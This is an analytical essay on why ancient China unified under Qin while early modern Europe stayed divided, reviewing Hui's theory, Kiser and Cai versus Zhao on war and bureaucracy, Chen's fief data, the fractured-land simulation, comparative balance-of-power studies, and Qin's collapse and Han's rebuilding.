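Others suggest that unification was easier because the Chinese states shared a culture. Hui answers with the historian John Fairbank's comparison of ancient China to Western Christendom, whose separate states also had a common culture. That seems a fair reply, since educated Europeans shared a religion until the Reformation and Latin for longer, and neither brought them under one government.

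Vidal Pérez (2024), in *Análisis comparado de los sistemas internacionales de la Antigua China*, reads Hui's own theory as a cultural one because it relies on the cruelty of Chinese rulers. He prefers to explain Europe by its extreme political fragmentation and geography. Fragmentation alone is not enough, though, since China also began with many small states. According to *The Claim*, northern China had well over a hundred political units a couple of centuries before unification.

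Hui acknowledges that European rulers used deceit less blatantly than Chinese rulers and did not slaughter defeated European armies. She accepts that norms may be part of the reason, but adds that a ruler who needed today's enemy as tomorrow's ally had good reason to spare his soldiers. Europeans were much less restrained in their colonies, where they had less need of such allies. Zhao adds that Chinese warfare became ruthless only late in the Warring States period, while European warfare grew crueller under Napoleon and reached extremes in the Second World War. This history does not fit the idea of a fixed Chinese or European attitude to violence. More recently, in *'Getting Asia right'*, Hui has warned scholars against exoticizing the differences between East and West.

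### Comparisons within Europe

Zhao's broadest objection is that ancient China and early modern Europe differ in countless ways. Any of these differences might have produced the different outcomes, and comparing only two cases cannot show which did. He thinks Max Weber's question, why capitalism arose in Europe and not in other civilizations of the same period, was better because it at least held time constant.

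He also thinks that explaining a single outcome is too easy, and that a good theory should explain several at once, such as why China developed both a bureaucracy and a single empire. But then Hui would have no suitable case to compare with China, because modern Europe developed bureaucracies without unifying and Rome unified its world without a Chinese-style bureaucracy.

Zhao is right that the comparison cannot prove that Hui's causes outweighed all the others, though the paired method was not designed to do that. Hui's stronger evidence comes from states that changed while much around them stayed the same. France had almost the same location, neighbours and weapons in 1780 as in 1800, but it was far more successful in war after it introduced conscription and reformed its taxes. Prussia's rise after the Thirty Years' War is a second such case, and Qin before and after 356 BCE is a third.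 None is a clean experiment, since the French Revolution, for example, also brought nationalism and, soon afterwards, Napoleon. But all three avoid the problem of comparing societies two thousand years apart.

The period after 1815 is a harder test for Hui's theory. By the late nineteenth century most of Europe's great powers had conscript armies, national taxes and professional officials, so the expedients could no longer protect the state system. Prussia unified Germany, but Germany then lost two world wars against large coalitions. Hui says stronger attempts at domination happened to meet stronger resistance. She may be right, but by 1945 Europe's system of states had survived for 130 years after Napoleon, much of that time without the weaknesses that supposedly preserved it.

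The European record supports Sinno's reading of Hui, in which reform leads to conquest only if rivals fail to keep pace. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, but by 1813 it had reformed its army and was fighting him again. None of the great powers that Qin helped to break recovered as Prussia did.

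## Statistical tests and simulations

Hui attributes the different fates of Prussia and Qin's rivals mainly to what governments did, but two other explanations give governments a smaller role. One is that long wars may produce strong bureaucracies wherever they happen, whatever rulers intend. The other is that geography may have favoured one empire in China and many states in Europe. Social scientists have tested both ideas with historical data and computer simulations.

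### War and the weakening of the nobility

In her chapter on Tilly, Hui writes that warfare produced bureaucracy in China long before it did in Europe. Kiser and Cai (2003), in *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China*, asked why Qin developed a partly bureaucratic government some two thousand years before European states did. They used agency theory, which studies how a ruler gets officials to do what he wants when he cannot watch them. A noble with his own land and soldiers can refuse an order that a salaried official has to obey. Nobles lose out when salaried officials replace them, so a ruler can usually make this change only when the nobles are too weak to stop him.

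They argued that war weakened China's nobles, led to better roads, gave rulers a model of bureaucratic organization and produced trained, disciplined men to fill official posts. When they compared Qin with other states and empires, they found that the main difference was how weak its nobility had become after an unusually long period of severe war.

Kiser and Cai describe Qin as more bureaucratic than any other state before the seventeenth century, but far from fully bureaucratic. Because Qin's rulers could not monitor their officials well, they relied on harsh punishments, created redundant posts and limited bureaucracy to the top of the administration. This last point fits poorly with the Liye files, which show officials controlling even the choice of village heads, but archaeologists had found those files only a year before the article appeared.

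In *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, Zhao (2004) objected that the biggest wars came too late to have caused bureaucratization. Using the *Shiji*, he counted twenty wars in the Warring States period with more than 20,000 reported casualties, fifteen of them between 317 and 256 BCE. By then China had already gone through two waves of bureaucratization. Chu and Jin had begun to put officials in charge of counties in the seventh century BCE, and the leading states had reorganized their governments between about 450 and 350.

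Zhao attributes the second wave to what he calls a feudal crisis. Jin's rulers had granted much of their conquered land to nobles, whose families grew so powerful that they reduced the dukes to puppets and fought one another. Jin then lost interest in foreign conquest. By Zhao's count, it conquered seventeen states in the seventh century BCE and only three between 592 and 453. In his account, the three families that divided Jin knew from experience what powerful nobles could do to a ruler, so they protected themselves by introducing bureaucracy, appointing officials to govern their new states.

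Kiser and Cai replied that Zhao had looked at only one of their four measures of war, casualties. The other three were how long the wars lasted, how often they occurred and what share of the population served in the army. China was at war in about 75 percent of the years between 722 and 222 BCE, and many small wars could wear down a nobility as effectively as a few enormous ones.

They also pointed out that Zhao himself dated the start of large-scale war to 405 BCE, and that five of six states began their reforms after that. By their dates, Wei began its reforms in 445, the state of Zhao in 403, Chu in 390, Qin in 384, Qi in 357 and Han in 355.

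The two sides also disagreed about Chu. Zhao found that at least 64 official titles existed there in the Spring and Autumn period. He also described a city wall that Chu's chief minister had built in 598 BCE. The plan specified the labour, food, earth and tools for each stage, and the wall was finished on schedule in thirty days. Kiser and Cai answered that neither is good evidence of bureaucracy, since French and Spanish kings multiplied titles to sell them and the Egyptians built the pyramids without a modern civil service. Kiser and Cai looked instead for appointment on merit, written rules within a central hierarchy and fixed salaries in money.

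The disagreement over the nobility is partly about words. Kiser and Cai accepted that nobles began the reforms in Wei, but argued that these men acted as rulers, against the interests of nobles in general. Their argument seems right and is compatible with most of what Zhao says about the feudal crisis.

The evidence on timing is weaker than either side suggests. Casualty figures may cluster after 317 BCE partly because Sima Qian relied on Qin's records and Qin was then fighting more of the wars. But the figure of 75 percent is also a poor measure of how badly any one state suffered, because a year counts even if only two of the hundred or more early states were fighting. Two years of large-scale war also could not have done much to the nobility of Zhao before its reforms of 403 BCE.

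Zhao's dates rule out the great battles of the third century as a cause of the main reforms. Centuries of smaller wars remain a possible cause, but the level of war across the whole system cannot explain why Chu's noble families kept more power than Qin's. A better test would compare separate places that faced different kinds of war.

### Counties, fiefs and strong neighbours

*State Formation and Bureaucratization* (Chen 2024) made such a comparison for Jin and Chu, the only two states with usable records of both counties and fiefs. The holder of a fief owned it, kept its taxes and commanded its soldiers, whereas a county belonged to the ruler, who received its taxes and could replace its magistrate. More counties therefore meant a more centralized state.

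Chen first used a mathematical model to work out which arrangement would suit a ruler in different kinds of war. Suppose a district brings in 100 in taxes, a magistrate would be paid 36 of that, and an enemy of strength 16 attacks. In the model, a defender who spends *m* on his forces wins with probability *m*/(*m* + 16). If he loses, he dies and gets nothing.

A lord who hopes to keep 100 does best by spending 24, which gives him a 60 percent chance of winning, while a magistrate who hopes to keep 36 does best by spending 8, which gives him a 33 percent chance. If the enemy's strength exceeds 36, the magistrate has no reason to fight. A ruler who grants a district as a fief gives up its taxes, but the district is more likely to survive.

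The advantage reverses in an attack, because a lord who refuses to join a campaign keeps his land, while a magistrate who refuses loses his post. If each would receive 36 percent of the plunder, the lord in this example joins only when the total plunder is worth more than about 267. The magistrate joins for much less, depending on what else he could live on if he lost his post. Chen therefore expected to find fiefs where a state faced danger and counties where it wanted to attack.

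The data cover 58 counties and 37 fiefs created between 772 and 496 BCE. Chen counted a district as on the border if the frontier or a foreign enemy was within 30 miles, about a day's walk for a horse. Chen classed Jin, Chu, Qin, Qi and the peoples outside the Zhou order as strong neighbours. The summary table in Chen's *Appendix for "State Formation and Bureaucratization"* (2024) shows a large difference between counties and fiefs.

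| | Counties | Fiefs |
|---|---|---|
| On the state border | 52% | 78% |
| With a strong neighbour | 16% | 54% |
| With a weak neighbour | 41% | 32% |

These percentages mean that 29 of the 95 districts had a strong neighbour, and 20 of those 29 were fiefs. Only 17 of the other 66 districts were fiefs. Most of Jin's fiefs lay on its western side, where they formed a barrier against Qin and several tribes.

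Chen then used regressions to control for differences between the two states, terrain roughness, suitability for millet and rice, and whether a district dated from early or late in the period. A district with a strong neighbour was still about 40 percentage points more likely to be a fief than an inland district, but having a weak neighbour made no measurable difference.

Chen checked several other differences between borders and the interior. Officials far from the capital are harder to supervise, but controlling for distance raised the estimate slightly, to 44 points. Controlling for how much irrigation would improve the land lowered it to 37. Neither threats from several directions nor a habit of sending rulers' relatives to particular places explained the pattern.

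Powerful nobles might also have forced rulers to grant them fiefs. They evidently had some influence, since Chen's appendix shows that high officials and their sons received 14 of the 32 ordinary fiefs. But their fiefs were no safer, as four of the 14 had no strong neighbour, compared with six of the 18 that went to lesser men. By contrast, none of the five fiefs that rulers gave to their own sons or to exiled foreign princes had a strong neighbour.

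The evidence on attack is less direct, because there is no record of which districts sent soldiers to which wars. Chen instead compared districts before and after they became counties. Once a district had a county government, Jin or Chu launched about 0.29 more attacks per decade 51 to 150 miles away, roughly a quarter more than the average. Attacks within 50 miles did not increase. However, a ruler planning a distant war might have set up a county to support it, in which case the plan would explain both the county and the attacks.

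The sample of fiefs may also be biased. Ancient accounts often mention a fief because a ruler granted it as a reward for distinguished service, so they may record more of the fiefs won in frontier wars than of those that families held quietly inland. But the gap is about 40 points, and many inland fiefs would have to be missing from the sample to account for all of it.

Chen concludes that wars of attack encouraged centralization while wars of defence encouraged rulers to give power away. If so, whether war produces bureaucracy depends on the kind of war. Zheng and Song, constantly under threat from the great powers around them, created only one county each before they disappeared. This supports Hui's argument that pressure from enemies need not lead to better government, and granting fiefs closely resembles one of her self-weakening expedients. It also suggests that Qin benefited from having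 fewer strong neighbours.

The finding is harder to apply to the reforms that mattered most. The data on districts end 140 years before Shang Yang's programme. Qin has no recorded counties from before 480 BCE, and 123 of the 193 recorded after that have no known date. Zhao thinks Wei was the first state to reform thoroughly perhaps because it had the worst position, with potential enemies on every side. Qin had been losing land to Wei for decades when Duke Xiao asked for proposals. Both cases are nearly the opposite of what Chen found in the earlier period.

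Chen suggests why the pattern could have changed. More educated men of modest birth became available as officials, and because they had few other prospects, they would serve on terms that a noble would refuse. In Jin and Chu, magistrates were already about 30 percentage points more likely than fief holders to come from minor families or none. A threatened Warring States ruler could therefore choose from many capable men who, like Shang Yang, depended on him, whereas earlier rulers had mostly had to rely on nobles.

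### A model of conquest on real terrain

A state's position affected how it governed itself and may also have affected how easily others could conquer it. In the late 1990s, Jared Diamond popularized the argument that mountains, dense forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China's heartland was easier to unite. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a simulation.

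The simulation divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 kilometres, about as far as a healthy adult walks in a day. China south of the Great Wall has 1,415 cells, and Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste has 1,285. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs for 500 five-year rounds, ending in 1500 CE.

In each round, a cell may come into conflict with one of its neighbours. The chance rises with the cell's productivity, measured as the calories of grain its land could yield, because rich land is more tempting. The most productive cell has a conflict every round, and one half as productive has a conflict in half of them. Productive neighbours are also the most likely opponents. If the two cells belong to different states, those states go to war; otherwise nothing changes.

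State 1 wins the war with probability *Y*₁ / [(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂)(1 + *g*)], where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the total productivity of the land each state holds, and *g* measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder fighting in the worse of the two contested cells. The winner takes only the losing side's contested cell, and if neither wins, the border stays where it is.

Suppose two states have productivities of 60 and 40. On flat land with a mild climate, *g* is close to zero, so the more productive state wins about 60 percent of the time and the other about 40 percent. In a cell more rugged than 90 percent of the others, *g* is 2. There the more productive state wins only 20 percent of wars and the other wins 13 percent, while the remaining two thirds change nothing.

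In this model, each cell a state conquers makes it stronger for the next war. On flat land, a state with ten average cells has a 91 percent chance of beating a neighbour with one. This is the positive feedback Hui describes, but the model has no alliances to counter it.

States can also lose land through secession. A border cell is more likely to secede if its terrain or climate is difficult and if its state has many border cells. In a state with 200 border cells, a very rugged border cell has a 0.4 percent chance of seceding each round, or about 18 percent over 250 years. At this rate, an empire covering all of Europe would need to conquer about 90 cells every 250 years to keep its size, while one covering China would need about 22.

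States can attack across the sea only over distances up to about 330 kilometres, and such conflicts are a tenth as likely as those on land. A state fighting on one side of a sea can use only a third of the resources it holds on the other side.

### Mountains, farmland and the main results

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's cells and adding up the results. A region under one state scores 1, and a region divided equally among five scores 0.2. They ran the simulation thirty times for each set of assumptions and averaged the scores. China's score passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds, around 500 CE, and approached 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2 after 500 rounds.

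They then removed the obstacles to conquest, the differences in farmland, or both.

| Mountains, climate and sea as obstacles | Differences in farmland | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Kept | Removed | Almost the same |
| Removed | Kept | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Removed | Removed | China and Europe unite at about the same pace |

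Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography is "sufficient but not necessary" to explain why China united and Europe stayed divided. It is sufficient because the same contrast appears in their simulations when all farmland is equally good. They call it unnecessary because China still unites before Europe when there are no obstacles, since its best farmland is concentrated in the north.

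This second conclusion is slightly too strong. When the model has no obstacles, differences in farmland explain why China unites earlier, but an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the rest of the continent. The model therefore needs something besides farmland to keep Europe divided for good, whether mountains, seas, climate or the secessions that difficult land makes possible.

The contrast between China and Europe otherwise holds under different estimates of farmland and different rules for choosing an opponent, and when rivers and the steppe are added. In one test, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues began with an empire the size of Charlemagne's in Europe and a China divided into seven regions, and China still ended up more united than Europe.

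The basic version does worse elsewhere. It produces large, lasting states across sub-Saharan Africa, where few states outside Ethiopia lasted long before 1500. In the Americas, it produces empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, although the most developed states there were in Mesoamerica and the Andes. The results improved after Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues allowed for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation and the slow spread of maize in the Americas. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers made them knowing what the answer should be. The match with China and Europe would be more impressive if the same version had worked on all continents.

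### China's own mountains and rivers

Hui rejects the idea that China was destined for a unified empire, and China's terrain partly supports her view. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the historian Philip Hoffman's figures, which show that more than 37 percent of modern China is mountainous, compared with little more than 10 percent of Europe. *Geography and Chinese History*, from The Scholar's Stage, also argues that China's land is just as fractured as the rest of the world's. In the Warring States period, mountains protected Qin and its enemies from each other, and the coalition of 318 BCE failed at the Hangu Pass.

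Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the position of mountains matters more than their number. China's highest land is in the west and south, leaving the northern plain largely unbroken. Europe's ranges help separate Italy and Spain from France, creating several centres of similar size. This is a good answer to the objection based on average ruggedness, and the simulation supports it.

The effect of rivers is more ambiguous, since an army can use one to carry supplies but has to cross it under attack. Making conquest easier along a river and harder from a river to the land beside it slowed China's unification only slightly in the simulations.

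Hui's objection is stronger if we ask about Qin in particular. In the basic simulation, every unification of China starts from the Central Plain, the middle Yangtze or the lower Yangtze, and none from Qin's home, the Guanzhong Plain in the northwest. That region produces an empire only after Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add the effects of the steppe and of loess, a soft, fertile soil. So geography may have made some Chinese empire likely without making Qin its likely founder.

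Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE, about seven centuries before China's average score passes 0.5 in the simulation. The two dates are not fully comparable, because the score includes China's far south, which lay outside the Warring States. But something besides terrain and farmland, most obviously Hui's reforms, may also have sped up conquest.

### States that choose sides

States in the fractured-land simulation never form alliances, because adding even simple strategies would have required too much computing power. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that alliances would strengthen their results. In Europe, several states of similar size could combine against the strongest. In China, they suggest, one large state formed early in the north, so resistance was futile and the others sided with it. They doubt that balancing was ever a Nash equilibrium there, where no state could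 do better by changing its own policy alone.

Their main example is the third century CE, when one state held the northern plain and the two others eventually fell. The Warring States period was different, because several of Qin's enemies still shared that plain until the 220s BCE. By Qi Haixia's count, half of the eight coalitions against Qin succeeded, so balancing was at least possible for a long time. A general tendency towards bandwagoning also cannot explain why four states fought Qin beside Qi in 287 and then joined Qin against Qi in 284.

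Older simulations used invented maps but let states choose more for themselves. In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka published a model in which states on a grid of hexagons attacked and allied by the rules of power politics, and its runs tended towards a single empire. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in 1990 and later compared different rules of behaviour. In their simulations, systems of many states lasted longer when enough members came to the aid of any state under attack. Lars-Erik Cederman found in the 1990s that strong defences and defensive alliances sometimes helped one state dominate by holding back other aggressors that might have become its rivals.

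None of these older results depended on China's terrain, so a universal empire can emerge from rules of behaviour alone. This weakens the case for geography as a complete explanation, but it does not show which rules the Warring States followed. On that question, the record of actual alliances is better evidence than any simulation.

The fractured-land model also leaves out state capacity, since two states with equal farmland always fight equally well. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues mention Qin's reforms only in a note, where they object that other states adopted them too. To test Hui's argument, they could have let one state raise more soldiers from the same land and seen how often it won, first in China and then in Europe.

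In similar simulations for Rome, neither a military advantage nor better farmland around the Mediterranean produced anything like the Roman Empire on its own. With both, larger empires appeared, although they did not regularly expand beyond the Alps. If the same was true in China, Qin's reforms would have mattered much more on the northern plain than among Europe's mountains and seas.

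## Other state systems, and China after unification

Rome and China are only two of the state systems that came under a single power. If most systems end that way, the European balance needs explaining more than Qin's victory does. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked this against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. Hui was one of the article's nine authors and wrote the companion book's chapter on China, so the Chinese case does not independently support her argument.

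### Eight case studies

Scholars built balance-of-power theory on European history, so more European evidence cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues, who edited the companion book, therefore chose systems outside modern Europe. The book's eight studies cover seven systems, because two of them concern Rome.

| System | Period studied | Leading power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
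| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria | Babylon and the Medes destroyed it by 609 BCE |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BCE | Persia | Failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BCE and after | Rome | Ruled the whole Mediterranean for about four centuries |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | Magadha, later under the Maurya dynasty | Broke up by the early 2nd century BCE |
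| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin | Collapsed after 15 years, but Han rebuilt the empire |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | Aztecs and Incas | Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China | Led its neighbours, mostly without annexing them |

Kaufman and colleagues call a system balanced if it has two or more great powers and none dominates. They count an action as balancing only if it aims to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joins that power against a local enemy is bandwagoning, however dangerous the enemy. By this rule, Yan was bandwagoning with Qin when it helped to ruin Qi in 284 BCE. The rule is reasonable, but applying it takes some hindsight, since Qi and Qin had looked about equal four years earlier.

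In their cases the outcome was hegemony "over and over again", which would have been enough to reject the theory. They also asked whether states had tried to balance and failed. States often had tried, but too late or against the wrong enemy.

We cannot tell from eight cases how often balances fail, especially since several of these systems are famous for the empire that ended them. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also examined how power was distributed in each decade across most of the recorded history of state systems. They found that balanced and unbalanced distributions were about equally common.

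However, a count of decades can hide how a system ended. If we class China as balanced from 656 to 221 BCE, and as dominated by one power from then until the Han dynasty fell in 220 CE, each period lasts 43 or 44 decades, ignoring interludes of civil war. Yet the balance failed only once, and it did not return for more than four centuries. Decades could therefore be split evenly between balance and hegemony even if balances nearly always collapse in the end.

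Over the long run, states have become fewer and larger. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimates that over 5,000 years the effective number of political units fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. An effective number gives large states more weight, so a hundred tiny ones barely change it. If the trend continued, the world would have a single state around the year 4000.

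The number of political units has fallen, but the extrapolated date is unreliable. Most of the decline came from governments absorbing villages and tribes that had no state, which cannot happen again. Since 1945, colonial empires have broken up into dozens of new countries. Kaufman and colleagues cite an argument that the growing acceptance of national self-determination helped cause this, and nobody could have extrapolated that from the size of ancient empires.

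### Assyria and Rome

Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, met effective resistance at first. In 853 BCE the kings of Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller states fought its army at Qarqar in Syria. The Assyrian king claimed a great victory, but he had to fight much the same coalition three more times. The coalition fell apart after the king of Damascus died, and Israel's new king paid tribute.

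Tiglath-Pileser III, who took the throne in 745 BCE, made Assyria much more dangerous. He enlarged the standing army, replaced local kings with governors and deported conquered peoples in large numbers. When Damascus and Israel attacked Judah in about 735 BCE, Judah's king paid Assyria to attack them. Assyria destroyed Damascus, then Israel, and kept Judah as a dependent state. Assyria's deal with Judah closely resembles the separate deals Qin made with its rivals four centuries later.

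But Assyria never fully absorbed Babylonia, which revolted repeatedly. The Medes, a people from the mountains of Iran who had been a minor concern for most of this period, became strong enough to attack the Assyrian heartland. In 612 BCE, they and the Babylonians took Nineveh, the capital. Assyria's rivals had combined and destroyed it, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but only after it had dominated the region for over a century. Less than eighty years later, Persia had conquered an even larger empire.

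Rome's rise in the east began when two Greek states asked it for help. Around 201 BCE, Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, who ruled much of western Asia, were expanding at the expense of Egypt, whose king was a child. Ancient writers say the two had secretly agreed to divide his possessions, though historians dispute this. The island state of Rhodes and the kingdom of Pergamon balanced against the nearest threat by calling in Rome, a stronger but more distant power. Rome defeated Philip in 197 and Antiochus a few years later, and after that no Greek state could match it. Philip's successor lost his kingdom in 168, and Egypt, the last of the large Hellenistic kingdoms, fell in 30 BCE.

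Rhodes and Pergamon had made the same kind of choice as Yan, and it may not have been a mistake. Kaufman and colleagues point out that states may reasonably side with a distant power against a weaker one next door, and only later discover which was the greater danger. Rhodes could hardly have been expected to let Philip conquer it in 200 BCE because Rome might dominate Greece fifty years later.

Rome is hard to classify under Hui's distinction between reforms and expedients. It conscripted its own citizens, which she would call self-strengthening. But its Italian allies provided about half of its soldiers, and private companies supplied its armies and later collected taxes in some of its richest provinces. Napoleon's allies deserted him, whereas most of Rome's stayed loyal even after Hannibal had destroyed several Roman armies. Rome had secured their loyalty by sharing land, plunder and,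 in some cases, citizenship. So a conqueror can rely on other people's soldiers if it gives them enough reason to stay, and this matters more than whether they were originally its own subjects.

### What separates balance from hegemony

In the comparison by Wohlforth and colleagues, a rising power was more likely to dominate if it could govern what it conquered and use the people and revenue for its next war. It was less likely to dominate if new states kept joining the system from outside.

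Assyria after 745 BCE and Qin after 356 BCE fit the point about government. Kaufman and colleagues also explain that rivals often fail to copy a successful administration because reforms take power from people at home who can resist them.

The arrival of new states is a larger addition to Hui's account. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe kept its balance because powers on its edge, above all Russia and later the United States, joined in whenever one state threatened to dominate the centre. Chu, Wu and Yue had entered the Chinese system from the south by the fifth century BCE, but no comparable power joined after that. When Qin began its last conquests, its six rivals had no outside power to call on. The steppe peoples to the north united under a Xiongnu ruler only around 209 BCE, twelve years after Qin's victory. In 200 BCE they trapped the first Han emperor on campaign, and for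 decades afterwards the Han court sent them silk, grain and princesses to keep the peace. If they had united fifty years earlier, either Zhao or Qin might have found an ally in them.

By contrast, Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had no consistent effect in their cases. Independent cities flourished both in mountainous Greece and on the plains of Mesopotamia, and mountains did not stop the Medes from uniting. This does not contradict the simulation in which terrain kept Europe divided, because that model compared only two regions closely, but its result may not hold elsewhere.

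### How balance-of-power scholars reply

Waltz believed that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) defend a narrower claim. They argue that balance-of-power theory was never universal, and that it applies to Europe and "perhaps to some other autonomous continental systems", but not to the global system of sea powers.

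Levy and Thompson give a good reason why states form alliances against leading land powers more often than against leading sea powers. A leading land power threatens its neighbours' territory, while a leading sea power mostly wants access to markets, so other states fear it less. Their data on the past five centuries show frequent coalitions against the strongest state in Europe. In the global system, more concentrated power led to fewer and smaller coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They therefore don't find it puzzling that no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War.

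This defends the theory well against the American case but poorly against ancient China, which was clearly a continental system. Assyria's victims also had good reason to fear for their land. If the theory covers only "some" continental systems, its defenders need to say in advance which ones, or "some" will come to mean those where balancing worked.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and thought the evidence was mounting against balance-of-power theory. The theory had combined the question of why states resist a powerful rival with the question of why power is sometimes evenly spread. Nexon proposed studying them separately, without assuming that resistance produces the even spread. This separation is useful for China, where five states balanced against Qin in 247 BCE and won, but power remained as lopsided as before.

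Waltz's defenders can still answer that every hegemony has ended. That is true of every case in the table except perhaps China, where the state that ended Qin's rule soon became another empire.

### The fall of Qin

The First Emperor died in 210 BCE while touring his eastern provinces. In Sima Qian's account, the chancellor Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao hid the death, forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. A bamboo manuscript now at Peking University gives a different version, in which the emperor himself approved the younger son. Either way, the new ruler executed many of his relatives and eventually Li Si.

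Revolt began the next year among 900 men on their way to guard the northern frontier. According to Sima Qian, rain delayed them, and they decided to rebel because the penalty for arriving late was death. A law found at Shuihudi makes that penalty doubtful, since labourers who arrived more than ten days late were fined one suit of armour. But the law concerned labour service and dates from before the revolt, so the rule for frontier guards may have been harsher.

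The revolt spread quickly through the conquered kingdoms. Qin's last ruler surrendered in 206 BCE, only fifteen years after unification.

Hui attributes Qin's collapse to the rising costs of expansion, an obstacle that remained after there were no rivals left to form a coalition. Qin had sent armies against the Xiongnu in the north and into the far south, while building roads, walls, palaces and an enormous tomb for its emperor. Each new frontier was farther from the capital and produced less revenue than the rich plains Qin had already taken. When the revolt broke out, large armies were far away. One southern commander never brought his troops back and founded his own kingdom.

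According to ancient texts, 300,000 men served on the northern campaign and 500,000 on the southern one, while 700,000 convicts worked on the palace and tomb. Together they would have been 7.5 percent of an empire of 20 million people, and roughly 30 percent of its working-age men. These figures are probably exaggerated, but even half that number would have been a very heavy burden on a farming economy, on top of ordinary taxes and labour service.

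Hui adds that the end of rivalry weakened the bargain that had given peasants land and legal protection in return for military service. After 221 BCE the court had no enemy that could conquer it, and badly treated subjects could no longer flee to a neighboring state, so the court could demand more and give less. The argument is plausible, but historians cannot compare a household's burden before and after unification from the surviving documents.

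Costs of this kind restrain any ruler who has to feed soldiers and pay officials, which is one reason to ask later whether AI could make dominance permanent. They brought down the Qin dynasty within a generation, but the balance of power returned for only a few years.

### Why Han could rebuild the empire

Xiang Yu, a general from Chu who led the strongest rebel army, divided the former empire among eighteen kings in 206 BCE. This was close to a return to the Warring States. One of the kings, Liu Bang, seized Qin's old home territory within months. He lost repeatedly to Xiang Yu over the next four years but won the war in 202 and founded the Han dynasty.

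Liu Bang's victory owed a good deal to Qin's institutions. When his men first entered the Qin capital, most of them reportedly looked for treasure, while his administrator Xiao He collected the government's laws, maps and registers. Xiao then stayed in the old Qin heartland and sent Liu new conscripts and grain after each defeat. Xiang Yu was the better general, but he had no comparable supply of men.

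These four years are a small second test of Hui's theory. A multistate system had returned, and once again it was conquered from Qin's territory, this time by Liu Bang, who also held Qin's records. His victory supports her emphasis on administration, but geography could also explain it, because he had gained Qin's easily defended basin as well.

Han kept most of Qin's laws and its system of commanderies and counties, but demanded less of its subjects. It cut the land tax to a fifteenth of the harvest and later to a thirtieth, and bought off the Xiongnu instead of fighting them. It also compromised on direct rule, leaving roughly the eastern half of the empire to kings, most of them soon the emperor's own relatives. In 154 BCE seven of these kings rebelled, much as Li Si had warned royal relatives would. The court defeated them in three months and took over the appointment of their senior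 officials. So Han took about half a century to restore the degree of central control that Qin had tried to impose at once.

### Whether people already wanted unity

Pines attributes both the empire's creation and its survival partly to ideas. In *The Everlasting Empire* (2012), he argues that the thinkers of the Warring States disagreed about almost everything except the need for political unity. The peace of 546 BCE and later treaties had failed, and war kept growing more destructive, so many thinkers concluded that only a single ruler could end it. When a king of Wei asked the philosopher Mencius how the world could be settled, Mencius answered that unity would settle it. Pines finds no thinker who defended a lasting system of separate states as good in itself.

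If he is right, the Chinese did not value a balance of power as Europeans did. Kaufman and colleagues note that some scholars credit that value for the stability of the European balance. Diplomats at Utrecht in 1713 wrote the balance of power into a peace treaty. A Chinese adviser could recommend *hezong* to his king as a way to survive, but not as a good way to organize the world.

Hui accepts that people wrote about unity but argues that Qin imposed it by force, and much evidence supports this. Mencius told the king of Wei that the world would be united by a man who took no pleasure in killing, a description that does not fit Qin. The conquered states fought hard, and the rebels of 209 BCE began by reviving them. The surviving texts may also be biased towards unity, because scholars under the Han empire edited many of them and had little reason to preserve a defence of independent kingdoms.

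The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they work best for different periods. An ideal of unity better explains why people accepted Han than why Qin won. Longing for peace did not defeat Zhao or Chu, but after Qin fell, Xiang Yu's eighteen kingdoms went straight back to war, which must have made Mencius look right.

Unity was also less continuous than the ideal suggests. The main periods of division were 220–280, 317–589, 907–979 and 1127–1279 CE. They total 556 years, about a quarter of the time between 221 BCE and the end of the monarchy in 1912. Including the years from 979 to 1127, when the Song dynasty shared the region with the powerful Liao empire, raises the proportion to a third.

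Motin (2024) treats two of these periods, the Three Kingdoms of the third century and the last decades of division in the sixth, as systems with three great powers. Both ended in reunification, as did the other periods of division. Waltz's theory fits these cases poorly, since the balance failed every time. But they are not separate tests, because each took place on the same land, among people who had inherited the same institutions and belief in unity. Nobody can tell from them whether the land, the institutions or the belief did most to restore the empire.

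That belief did not always prevent coexistence. In 1005 the Song and Liao rulers made a treaty in which each recognized the other as an emperor. Song paid Liao silver and silk every year, and the peace lasted for more than a century.

### What the end of rivalry did to the state

If war built Qin's administration, one might expect peace to weaken it. In Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang asks why China, which had a centralized bureaucracy before the Roman Empire existed, had such a weak government by the nineteenth century.

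Wang cites Hoffman's estimate that early modern China was fighting other states in 56 percent of years, slightly more than England (53 percent) or France (52 percent). But Wang and Mark Dincecco found that more than 65 percent of China's conflicts from 1000 to 1799 were rebellions and civil wars, while most of Europe's were battles and sieges between rival states. Europe had an average of nearly 85 sovereign states in those centuries, compared with 1.5 in China.

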